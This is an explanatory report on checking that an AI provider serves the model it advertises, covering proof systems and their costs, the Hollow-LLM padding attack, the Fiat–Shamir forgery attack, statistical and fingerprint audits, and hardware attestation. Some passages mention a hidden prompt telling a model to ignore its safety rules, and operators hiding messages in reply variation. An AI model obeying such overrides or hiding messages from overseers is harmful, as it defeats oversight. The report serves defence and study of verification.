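Attestable, a startup, reports 53 tokens a second on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 on a batch of four shorter ones. Its prover can't yet handle sequences longer than 16,000 tokens, though Gemma 4 itself accepts 256,000, and it rounds the inputs to matrix products to 8-bit integers. The company calls these alpha results. Its technical post doesn't name the proof system, and noze found no field size or soundness analysis there. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, meaning a forger would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but outsiders can't check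 this or rerun the benchmarks. A prover with weak security parameters can be faster than one with strong parameters, so the 53 tokens a second are hard to interpret.

The other rows are hard to compare too, because the models, chips and input lengths all differ. *Sable* (2026), which presents another new prover, partly corrects for this by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and weights. By this measure, zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token, FlashProve 0.56, and Sable 0.48 to 0.75 on a model with 32 billion weights. FlashProve's figure counts only the weights that the model uses for a given token, and it is for texts of at most 1,024 tokens, where attention takes little computation. Part of Sable's lead over zkLLM comes from a GPU with 3.5 times as many cores. The guarantees also differ, because Sable doesn't hide the weights yet, while zkLLM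 and FlashProve do.

FlashProve is fastest when it proves about 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. Razzaq reports 17 tokens a second for a single request, so a clinic would wait about a minute for a proof of one 1,024-token exchange. The doctor could read the summary in the meantime, since the provider can produce the proof afterwards.

### The price of proving every answer

Anthropic compared FlashProve with the same model running without proofs on eight H100s, and proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across runs and 94 times as much at the heaviest load (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Older systems have higher overhead. When Xia and colleagues ran one layer of a 7-billion-weight model through zkLLM, proving took 249 to 341 times as long as the plain computation. Some published ratios need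 checking. *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, describes a thousandfold overhead, but noze found that its own timings of 0.6 and 0.008 seconds give a ratio of 75.

Suppose the clinic's summary costs one cent to generate. At FlashProve's highest ratio, the proof would add 94 cents. If the provider proved only one summary in a hundred, the average cost per summary would be just under two cents. The clinic would have to pick those summaries at random after receiving them all, so that the provider could not cheat only on the others. A provider that used the wrong model for 300 summaries would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of going undetected. Xia and colleagues list a version of this, "commit first, prove later", among the field's open problems. The provider would commit to its intermediate values as it computes and produce proofs only on demand.

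Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. The clinic downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once, then 18.8 MB for each proof, and each check takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. For proofs of 100 summaries a day, it would download about 1.9 GB and use 35 minutes of processor time daily.

### Where the cost arises

GPUs are fast at AI because they have matrix circuits that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in bulk. Proof systems based on elliptic curves work with numbers about 256 bits long. With 32-bit arithmetic, multiplying two of these by the schoolbook method takes 64 smaller multiplications, and the prover must also reduce the result modulo a prime. Newer systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which suit a GPU's ordinary integer units much better. Xia and colleagues note that until very recently provers did not use the GPU's matrix circuits.

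The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, while a GPU that only runs the model can quickly discard most of them. LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head scores the tokens of the text against one another. A text of 2,048 tokens produces up to 4.2 million scores per head and 4.3 billion in all, and doubling its length quadruples the number. In Xia and colleagues' tests of zkLLM, recomputing the intermediate values in finite-field arithmetic took 32% of the proving time for 1,024 tokens and 44% for 2,048.

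Commitments add to the prover's work, because it must encode and hash the committed data or multiply it into points on a curve. The prover needs to commit to the weights only once. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to Maverick's weights, and the commitment then covers about 16 million requests. The time needed to open it barely depends on the length of the text. In a related prover for fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model on new data, Xia and colleagues measured about 11.5 seconds for opening the weights at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time for opening the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Designers therefore try to commit to fewer intermediate values. Song removed 2.36 billion committed values from the lookup part of an earlier design, and the replacement proves a table structure with 16.8 million entries in about two seconds.

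Choosing a commitment scheme mostly means trading proof size against speed. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments. The hash-based proof was about seven times larger, at 6.56 MB, but took a third less time to produce and 60% less time to check. The two versions used different fields, so the commitments may not account for the whole difference.

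Memory limits which inferences can be proved at all. For Gemma 3, with only 270 million weights, DeepProve's use of main memory rose from 60 GB at 64 tokens to 260 GB at 1,024. FlashProve can handle Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, on one 80 GB GPU by keeping the weights in about 290 GB of main memory and loading them onto the GPU a piece at a time. Maverick is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, about 17 billion, and FlashProve's work grows mainly with that smaller number.

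There is no single bottleneck to remove. Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM. Some saved time and others added it, and the total fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

### The Hollow-LLM attack

If the clinic pays for all this and every proof checks out, it knows that the provider holds weights that match the commitment and produce the summary, but not what those weights are like.

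*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider can exploit this. The provider owns a small model but advertises a large one. It publishes the large architecture, fills it with the small model plus extra weights that contribute nothing, and commits to the result. It then answers requests by running only the small model. If someone asks for a proof, it proves the large computation, which gives the same answer as the small model.

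One construction adds layers that don't change the model's output. Each sublayer of a transformer adds its result to its input, computing *x* + *f*(*x*). If its weights are all zero, *f*(*x*) is zero and the output is just *x*. A provider with a six-layer model can therefore append six such layers and advertise the model as having twelve.

The other adds width, which is harder because transformers repeatedly normalise their values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Extra zeros would change both, so the provider repeats the values instead. For example, (1, 3) and (1, 3, 1, 3) both have mean 2 and standard deviation 1. They normalise to (−1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), so the copies stay identical. Each weight matrix contains the small model's matrix once per copy, arranged so that the copies don't mix. At the end, the large model uses only one copy or averages them.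 Some models use the same table to read tokens in and to score the next token. With two copies, every score would then double, so the provider halves the final values first.

The width construction fails if the architecture marks each token's position with fixed sine waves, because the verifier computes those waves from the declared width and they don't repeat in the way the provider needs. The depth construction still works on such architectures. Most newer models mark positions in other ways.

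Gong and colleagues tested the attack with zkGPT's proof procedure. They presented a small model, with 6 layers and a width of 512, as one with 12 layers and a width of 1,024. Every proof verified. An honest model of the larger size took 3.1 times as long as the small model to generate each token, while the hollow model ran at the small model's speed. Proving the honest and hollow models took almost the same amount of work, 4.81 and 4.74 times as much as proving the small model.

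So the provider saves on running the model but not on proving. If it had to prove every answer at FlashProve's ratio of 94, cutting its running cost to a third would lower its total cost by less than 1%. If it proved one answer in a hundred, it would save about a third. Checking answers at random therefore makes this attack worthwhile, though it also makes proofs affordable. Even a provider that had to prove every answer might want its model to look bigger, for example if customers pay by model size.

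The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference doubted that providers have much reason to exaggerate a model's size. Users judge models largely by the quality of their answers, so they may notice a large exaggeration, and a small one saves the provider little. That seems right for a clinic that tests the summaries before it signs a contract, but it is less reassuring for a regulator whose rules depend on model size.

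Requiring a proof that the weights are not zero would not help much. Gong and colleagues expect that an attacker could find other weights with the same effect. Ruling out all of them would be difficult.

If the weights are open, the clinic can detect a hollow model because its commitment won't match the developer's published file. Gong and colleagues therefore exclude this case from their attack. If the weights are closed, the clinic has no published file to compare the commitment with. When the developer and the provider are separate firms, the developer can publish the commitment, which protects the clinic against a dishonest provider but not a dishonest developer. An auditor with access to the weights could vouch for the commitment, but the clinic would then have to trust the auditor, which is "1 of 1" on Buterin's scale.

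### Rounded versions of the right model

A comparison with the public file works only if both sides use the same numbers. Developers usually publish weights in 16-bit floating point, while provers often need a lower-precision version. The clinic can recompute the commitment for that version only if the rounding method is public and always gives the same result. Anthropic avoided the problem in its tests by using Maverick weights that were already available in 4-bit form.

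The provider also has to serve the version that it proves. Anthropic's cost comparison is between proofs for the 4-bit weights and ordinary serving of an 8-bit version. A provider that proved the 4-bit version but served the 8-bit one would sometimes have no valid proof for the answer it sent. An honest provider would therefore serve the 4-bit model, and the clinic would get summaries from a model that may do worse than the one in the developer's published test results. The clinic can't tell this from the proof unless it knows which version the commitment belongs to.

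Designers also differ in how tightly they specify the arithmetic. *Sable* specifies how every value is rounded, so a given input has exactly one correct set of results. zkLLM's softmax check tolerates small deviations.

### Bugs in the software

A soundness theorem applies to a protocol and doesn't rule out errors in the program the clinic runs. Xia and colleagues found a serious gap in a reworked version of zkLLM's public code that they used for their timing tests. The program rejected shortened weight files and corrupted intermediate values, but it accepted proofs after they had changed the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim. A provider could have swapped the model and passed every check. They attribute this gap to the code, and the published protocol does bind the weights.

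The FlashProve team tried to rule out such errors with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved in Lean that their protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, and wrote a slow Lean verifier that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. They also supply a faster C++ verifier for everyday use, which agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all match. Somebody also still has to check that the Lean statements express what a user would want, because a valid proof could establish the wrong claim.

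The prover has no such formal backing, which matters more to the provider than to the clinic. Soundness holds against any prover, even a malicious one, so a mistake in the prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim. But it could leak the provider's weights, for instance if the software reused random numbers that should hide them.

The clinic therefore needs to trust the verifier. Since FlashProve's code is public, this is a "few of N" assumption on Buterin's scale. Nobody outside Attestable can yet check its prover for bugs.

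### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

Even flawless code depends on the Fiat–Shamir transform, which uses a hash function to generate the verifier's challenges. Cryptographers have known for two decades that the transform can fail for some protocols, but the earlier examples were artificial. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard protocol based on GKR. zkGPT and DeepProve also build on GKR.

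Normally a cheating prover has to settle on its false values before it learns the challenge. The attack avoids this by putting the hash function inside the computation being proved. The computation can then calculate the challenge that the hash will produce, along with false values that pass for that challenge. The attack doesn't depend on a weakness in the hash function, and the three cryptographers showed how to build such a computation for any hash function.

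They also showed that for any program and any chosen output, someone can write a second program that behaves identically but comes with a convincing proof that it produced that output, even if it didn't. A clinic that wants to rely on a proof therefore has to care about how the program is written as well as what it computes. If the provider supplies the program, the clinic could be accepting one built to allow false proofs.

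An ordinary transformer does not contain the proof system's hash function, so a clinic that insists on a standard, published architecture avoids the attack as demonstrated. This assurance is weaker than a proof, because the provider still chooses the weights of a closed model and large networks can in principle compute hash functions. Using that ability to forge a proof would be a separate and probably difficult step.

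Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev responded with *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025). They combine the hash function with a proof of work, a puzzle that takes computing effort to solve, so that a program can't easily predict its own challenges. They proved that their version resists this family of attacks in an idealised model, but the proof doesn't cover a concrete hash function. A clinic can avoid the problem by sending random challenges itself, but then it loses the reusable proof that the transform provides.

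### The assumptions that remain

The mathematical assumptions the clinic has to accept depend mainly on the prover's commitment scheme. zkLLM relies on the discrete logarithm assumption, and DeepProve relies on a variant of KZG with its trusted setup. FlashProve is built on hash functions, and Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers. Any prover that uses Fiat–Shamir also relies on the random-oracle idealisation.

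None of these assumptions has been proved. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This long-standing hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a list of simple logical conditions, takes exponential time in the number of variables. An attacker can write the search for a hash collision as a 3-SAT problem, so the refutation raises the question of whether commitments are now at risk.

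The refutation alone does not break the commitment schemes above. It concerns how running time grows as problems get very large, and an algorithm can beat exponential growth and still be too slow at practical sizes. For example, an algorithm that needs 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps for *n* variables would refute the hypothesis. Writing the search for a collision in SHA-256, a widely used hash function, as 3-SAT takes tens of thousands of variables. With 50,000 variables, that algorithm would need about 2³²⁰⁰ steps, while a simple search finds a collision in about 2¹²⁸. An attacker would need a far faster algorithm for problems of this size, or a weakness in the hash function itself. The schemes' security does not depend on the hypothesis, but its refutation is a reason to prefer provers whose hash function or commitment scheme the provider can replace.

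## How can a swapped model be caught without a full proof?

Full proofs take a lot of computation, and the clinic may not need that much certainty if its main worry is model substitution, where the provider serves a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises. A check that takes less computation may miss some swaps and still be useful if it will probably catch a provider that swaps models regularly.

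### Evidence of substitution

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. At each endpoint, one of nine companies served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. The replies from 11 endpoints differed statistically from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

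These results don't show whether a provider compressed the weights, watermarked its output or made a mistake in the code that picks the next word. A provider can also pass after changing the model. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test while using quantisation, which it disclosed.

Unofficial resellers do worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to closed models without documenting how they obtain it. The study found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and audited three popular ones, with eight models each. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which sends chosen questions and compares the replies with a database of known models. At two resellers, for example, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

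On endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up themselves, the fingerprint wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But in four of the 11 failures, the best match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, which a reseller trying to save money has little reason to serve, so some failures may be misidentifications. The three resellers were chosen for their popularity and model coverage, so 11 in 24 is not an estimate for the whole market.

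The most worrying result for a clinic is that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly through Google's own API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprint still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so checking the model's identity did not detect whatever caused the drop.

### Why identical requests get different replies

If the weights are public, the obvious check is to run a copy of the model, send it the same request and compare the replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, using two open models and 100 requests, with the models set to always choose the most likely word. The replies from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from their own copy.

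Part of the reason is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on how busy the provider is. A GPU handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that adding requests to a batch generally changed the results for the first request, although the wording of the added requests made no difference.

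In other systems, the wording of the rest of the batch can affect an input's result. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports measurements on software that turns text into lists of numbers for search. Changing only the batch size changed those numbers by about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. With a form of 8-bit rounding whose scale depends on the whole batch, the other inputs changed them by up to 0.03.

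These differences matter only when two candidate words are nearly tied. Then one machine may write "mild" where another writes "slight", and because each word depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the two summaries can diverge. A check therefore has to compare many replies, tolerate small numerical differences, or remove them.

### Tests that use only the replies

Statistical tests on replies need no cooperation from the provider. The auditor needs an account and a trustworthy copy of the model.

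Gao and colleagues collected about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the API and the reference model. Their test counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. Suppose two reference replies agree at 20 positions on average, and so do two API replies. If a reference reply and an API reply also agree at 20 on average, the distance between the two sources is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they agree at only 14, the distance is 12. To check whether a distance of 12 could be due to chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the replies into two random groups and count how often the groups are at least that far apart.

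In simulations, the test's median detection rate for compressed or watermarked models was 77.4%. It caught all swaps between models from different families and about three-quarters of those between closely related Llama models. Each audit of a live endpoint cost less than a dollar. In controlled trials by Zhang and colleagues, the same test missed 19% of swaps and wrongly flagged 5% of honest endpoints.

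A provider that expects an audit is much harder to catch. Cai and colleagues simulated such a provider, which sent 20% of requests to an 8-bit version of a large Llama model and the rest to the original. The test flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Simpler checks are worse at detecting compression. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original models from compressed ones by their writing, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because a compressed model gives the same name as the original and a hidden instruction can make any model give a false one.

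*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder to recognise. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once, and generates 100 replies to each prompt on a local copy of the model. The auditor then scores every reply by how unusual its words are according to the local copy, and ranks the API's reply among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the API's replies repeatedly rank near one end, the models differ.

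Zhu and colleagues averaged their test's detection rate over every share of swapped requests, from 0% to 100%. The average was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit versions of three models. For 8-bit versions it was 5% to 13%, and the test is set to flag up to 5% of honest providers. The average rose to between 86% and 90% when the provider had added a hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. They have not tested the method against a provider that knows about it.

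Comparing exact text can also raise false alarms. Zhu and colleagues ran a version of Gao's test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face. The test flagged the endpoint every time because the API left out a space at the start of each reply. When the space was restored, the detection rate fell to 21%.

Some APIs also return the probability the model gave to each word. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone, because even slight compression changes them. But rounding changes them too, and a provider can stop publishing them. As of March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely words and Anthropic's returned none.

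All these tests are also limited for closed models, because the only reference is the developer's own API. The clinic can check a reseller against that API, but it can check the developer only against the developer's earlier replies.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

A provider that cooperates a little can send evidence from inside the computation. In *TOPLOC*, a scheme by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), the provider records the 128 largest activations (intermediate values) in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It encodes these values and their positions as a 258-byte polynomial, whereas storing all the last layer's values for 32 tokens of an 8-billion-weight Llama model would take 262 KB.

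The auditor runs the advertised model over the request and the finished reply in a single forward pass, which is much faster than generating the reply one token at a time, and compares the resulting values with the provider's. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. With the 16-bit format that Ong and colleagues tested, the auditor accepts the reply if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas of the values whose exponents match are close on average.

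The scheme uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. In a test with 2,000 requests, 99.5% of the exponents of the 128 largest values matched exactly. In experiments with three models, Ong and colleagues changed the model, the prompt or the precision, and report that the scheme caught every change and raised no false alarms. The values also stayed within the limits when the provider and the auditor used different GPUs.

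If the auditor checks only the fingerprint, the provider can cheat by writing the reply with a small model and then running the large model over the finished text once, just as the auditor does. This produces a genuine fingerprint, although the large model didn't choose the words. The auditor therefore also has to check that the large model would plausibly have chosen them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes how a team trained a model using replies generated on computers it did not control, combines TOPLOC with checks on how the words were sampled.

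The auditor also needs a GPU and the model's weights. A clinic could hire someone to audit an open model, but for a closed model it would depend on an auditor the developer trusts with the weights.

### Opening parts of the computation

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) aims to let a client without a GPU do the checking. The provider commits to the activations and sends the commitment with the reply. The client then picks some layers, favouring those that matter most to the output, and the provider opens the commitment at those layers. For LLaMA 2, this adds 0.97% of the inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the client. The scheme needs a trusted setup, as KZG does.

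Baser and colleagues acknowledge that a valid opening does not show where a value came from. Their guarantee about the reply is statistical and depends on which layers the client picks, so tampering in other layers may go undetected.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, tie the opened values to the weights. Somebody first publishes a reliable commitment to the weights. With each reply, the provider commits to the full trace, the list of all intermediate values. The client then checks one random path through the network:

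1. It picks a random value in the last layer.
2. The provider opens that value, all the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. The client recomputes the value. With inputs 4 and 1 and weights 2 and 3, for example, the weighted sum should be 11.
4. The client picks one of those inputs at random and checks it in the same way, and continues until it reaches the request itself.

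Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single values at random, but models that behave differently may still have similar early layers, so many of those checks would pass. A complete path always includes the late layers and ends at the request, which the provider can't change.

They compared their method with zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. They ran all the timings on the same desktop computer and took zkLLM's proof size from its paper.

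| | zkLLM | One random path |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time | 388.3 s | 5.8 ms to commit to the trace |
| Data sent | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Client's time | 2.36 s | 12.44 ms |

The provider's work is about 67,000 times faster, but the guarantee is weaker. The evidence for it is strongest when the provider runs a different model and commits truthfully to what that model did. In experiments with the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5%, Anchuri and colleagues could tell the two apart on the paths they sampled. They also tried to forge traces to fit the committed weights, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing.

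A provider that changes very little is harder to catch. If it alters one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting that value. The client would need about 2,800 paths, or almost 10 GB of data at 3.4 MB per path, for an even chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection against such tampering in language models as an open problem. Every opening also reveals some of the weights, so the method in its current form suits open models better than closed ones.

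### Running the request again

A second party can also rerun the model and compare results. In *VeriLLM*, a provider commits to its intermediate values, and an unpredictable random function selects which of those values other machines must match. Since these verifiers process the finished reply in one pass, checking costs about 1% as much as generating it. The scheme needs only one honest verifier ("1 of N" on Buterin's scale).

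But verifiers have a reason to skip the work, because if nearly all replies are honest, a verifier that always reports "correct" will nearly always be right. *VeriLLM* therefore makes verifiers commit to their own recomputed values and open a random selection, and they lose a deposit if these don't match. The clinic also gives up confidentiality to gain integrity, since every verifier that reruns the request has to read the patient's note.

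Any check that tolerates rounding differences also gives the provider some room to cheat. Cankaya considers agreements between rival states to restrain AI development, where an operator might hide messages in the variation between replies or run undeclared computations. An exact comparison would leave much less room for either.

Batch-invariant kernels are one way to get exact results. Kernels are the small programs that a GPU runs, and batch-invariant ones always add numbers in the same order, however many requests are in the batch. According to Cankaya, an early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the kernels it wrote for its V4 models.

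Cankaya instead keeps the kernels unchanged and has the provider record the conditions of each run: the GPU type, the software versions, the weights and their number format, how the model is split across GPUs, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider logs only one extra number per forward pass. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs matched in every bit, even on different GPUs of the same type at two cloud companies. The exceptions were certain kernels for compressed weights, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

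The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the results of several Nvidia GPUs bit for bit, and checked it on a complete forward pass of a model with 4 billion weights. Because hardware and software differ in how they round, the auditor can tell from the last digits which ones produced a result. Even a slightly compressed model would fail the audit. However, a GPU also rounds differently when it generates text token by token than when it processes a finished text. An exact audit would therefore have to repeat the generation step by step, and would lose much of the speed of *VeriLLM*'s checks.

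### Disputes between providers

The clinic could also send each request to two providers and investigate only when they disagree. This is called refereed delegation, and *Verde* (2025) adapts it to neural networks. A referee finds the first step where the two computations differ and recomputes only that step.

The search is short because each comparison halves the range. If the computation has a million steps, the referee first compares the two providers' results at step 500,000. If the results match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. After about 20 comparisons, one step remains. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version for two servers, in which the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size.

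Two honest providers with different GPUs would often disagree because of rounding, so *Verde* comes with RepOps, a library of operations that give identical results on different hardware. Running everything twice at least doubles the computation, and the total overhead with RepOps stays below a factor of ten. That is far less overhead than a full proof adds, but both providers see the patient's note.

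The method also assumes that at least one provider is honest. If both serve the same cheap model, whether by agreement or because they buy from the same wholesaler, no dispute arises. The three resellers that Zhang and colleagues audited may illustrate this risk. On the medical questions, each agreed with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in between 49.57% and 49.65% of cases. A shared source would explain such similar rates, although Zhang and colleagues stress that performance figures can't establish the cause.

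### How many requests to audit

As with full proofs, the clinic can check only a random sample of replies. Suppose the provider swaps the model on 5% of requests and the clinic audits 1%. The chance that a given request is both swapped and audited is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the chance that it is not is 0.9995. After 10,000 requests, the chance that at least one audit has hit a swapped request is

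1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

By then the clinic has audited only about 100 requests. If each audit costs 1% as much as the original reply, as in *VeriLLM*, auditing adds about 0.01% to the bill.

The calculation assumes that the clinic picks requests at random and that the provider can't predict which ones. *INTELLECT-2* describes a suitable arrangement, in which the provider submits its evidence for every batch before it knows which batches the validators will check.

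The calculation also assumes that every audit is conclusive. If an audit detects a swapped reply only one time in five, the chance of catching the swap after 10,000 requests drops from 99.3% to 63%. If an audit has a 1 in 4,096 chance of detection, as with the smallest tampering in Anchuri and colleagues' scheme, the figure is about 0.1%. Audits can also produce false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 3% of honest replies, an honest provider has a 95% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 audits.

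Auditing 1% of requests leaves 99% of swapped replies unexamined, even if each check is conclusive, so deterrence depends on the penalty for the swaps that are caught. If a provider saves half a cent on each swap, it breaks even when the penalty is 50 cents for each one the clinic finds, so the penalty must be higher than that to deter it.

Random audits work best against cheating that happens often. If the provider swaps the model on one request in 1,000, the clinic has about a 10% chance of noticing within 10,000 requests. If somebody falsifies a single patient's summary, the chance of catching it is 1%. The clinic would have to check every summary where one error could do serious harm.

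## How does hardware attestation vouch for the serving code?

A clinic that audits 1% of its summaries will probably miss a single falsified one, and the audit doesn't hide the patient's note from the provider. Hardware attestation can help with both problems. The provider runs its serving code in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and before the clinic sends the note, the hardware signs a statement of which code it has loaded. The clinic's software can check that statement for every connection with little computation, but the clinic has to trust the chip makers.

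MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. Confidential virtual machines avoid both limits. The processor encrypts the memory of an entire virtual computer, including its operating system, so it can run ordinary AI software. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, since a flaw in the operating system can now expose the note.

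### From the chip to an encrypted connection

The Canadian AI company Cohere runs its models for business customers in a service named Model Vault. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* sets out the procedure for the encrypted version. For the clinic, on AMD processors, it would go like this:

1. AMD builds a secret into each processor during manufacture. The processor derives a signing key from it that ordinary software cannot read.
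2. When the virtual machine starts, the platform hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware and the operating system's kernel to the serving program. This is measured boot, and the result is the measurement.
3. The virtual machine generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
4. A proxy, a small program on the clinic's own computer, sends a nonce, which is a random number that it uses only once. The processor signs a report that covers the nonce, the measurement, the virtual machine's public key, and settings such as whether debugging is off.
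5. The proxy checks the signature against AMD's chain of certificates, in which AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs one for the processor's key.
6. The proxy compares the measurement with the reference value that Cohere has published.
7. If everything matches, the proxy encrypts the note with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Otherwise it refuses to connect.

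Measured boot relies on a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If *R* is its current value, the machine computes the next value before it runs the next component:

*R*(new) = *H*(*R*, *H*(component))

Suppose somebody inserts a program that copies notes. The machine adds the program's hash to *R* before running it, when the program can't yet tamper with anything. The final value then differs from the reference value, and no later software can change it back.

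The nonce stops the provider from replaying an old report. Without it, the provider could record a genuine report in January, install different software, and send the same report in March. The public key stops the provider from forwarding the clinic's nonce to a machine running the expected software, returning that machine's report, and handling the clinic's traffic on another computer. The proxy encrypts the note to the key in the report, so the other computer could not read it.

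On Intel processors, a service called Intel Trust Authority examines the report and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy checks. Intel also offers proof that this service ran unmodified code in Intel's own TEEs. This proof protects the clinic against a rogue employee at the service, but not against a flaw in Intel's hardware, because the token and the proof both depend on that hardware.

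The clinic has to inspect Cohere's proxy or rely on somebody who has, because the proxy makes all the checks and the clinic would not notice if it skipped the comparison in step 6. Cohere's *Security Model* therefore slightly overstates the case when it lists Cohere among the parties that a customer does not need to trust. Cohere concedes that some firmware from the chip makers and the cloud platform is closed source. Attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and which version it is, but outsiders cannot read its source code.

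Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that a Stanford group found no off-the-shelf code for protecting the whole path from a laptop to a confidential GPU, so the group wrote its own. Google Cloud now publishes a software kit that lets an app set up an attested connection and send encrypted prompts over it.

### Adding the GPUs

Encrypting the CPU's memory would achieve little if the note then went to an ordinary GPU, so NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential-computing mode. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the confidential virtual machine and the GPU set up an authenticated, encrypted session, so the host computer can read only ciphertext on the link between them. The GPU also produces signed measurements of its firmware, driver and settings. An NVIDIA service compares these with NVIDIA's reference values, and the clinic's proxy checks the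 result.

The clinic now trusts two chip makers. A serious flaw at either one could expose the note, so on Buterin's scale this is "N of N" with N equal to 2. This is still better than the original chain, where the provider's administrators and the cloud operator could each read the note as well.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) also covers AI chips that have no confidential mode. The operator can attach such a chip to the protected virtual machine and use hardware rules to block other programs from accessing it. The note then travels to the chip unencrypted, and according to the paper, this approach is not fully secure.

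Large models need several GPUs. A model with 400 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 400 GB, so it needs at least five GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Values computed from the note pass between these GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those links out of their design. With several H100s, NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. The later Blackwell chips encrypt NVLink traffic too. The protection therefore depends on which generation the provider uses, and the clinic's software should check evidence from every GPU.

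### The overhead

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that serves Llama-3 8B on an Intel TDX processor and an H100. The paper separates the delay added by the prototype's software from the slowdown that the confidential hardware causes on its own. The software adds a single-digit percentage to the GPU's forward-pass time. Attestation is the largest part of this delay, but it adds only a few milliseconds per request because a gateway stores each signed report and reuses it for many requests.

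If producing and checking a report takes two seconds and 1,000 requests share it, the added time averages two milliseconds per request. A stored report may be some minutes old, but the matching private key exists only in the attested virtual machine, which limits the risk. The main danger is that a chip maker has revoked a certificate in the meantime.

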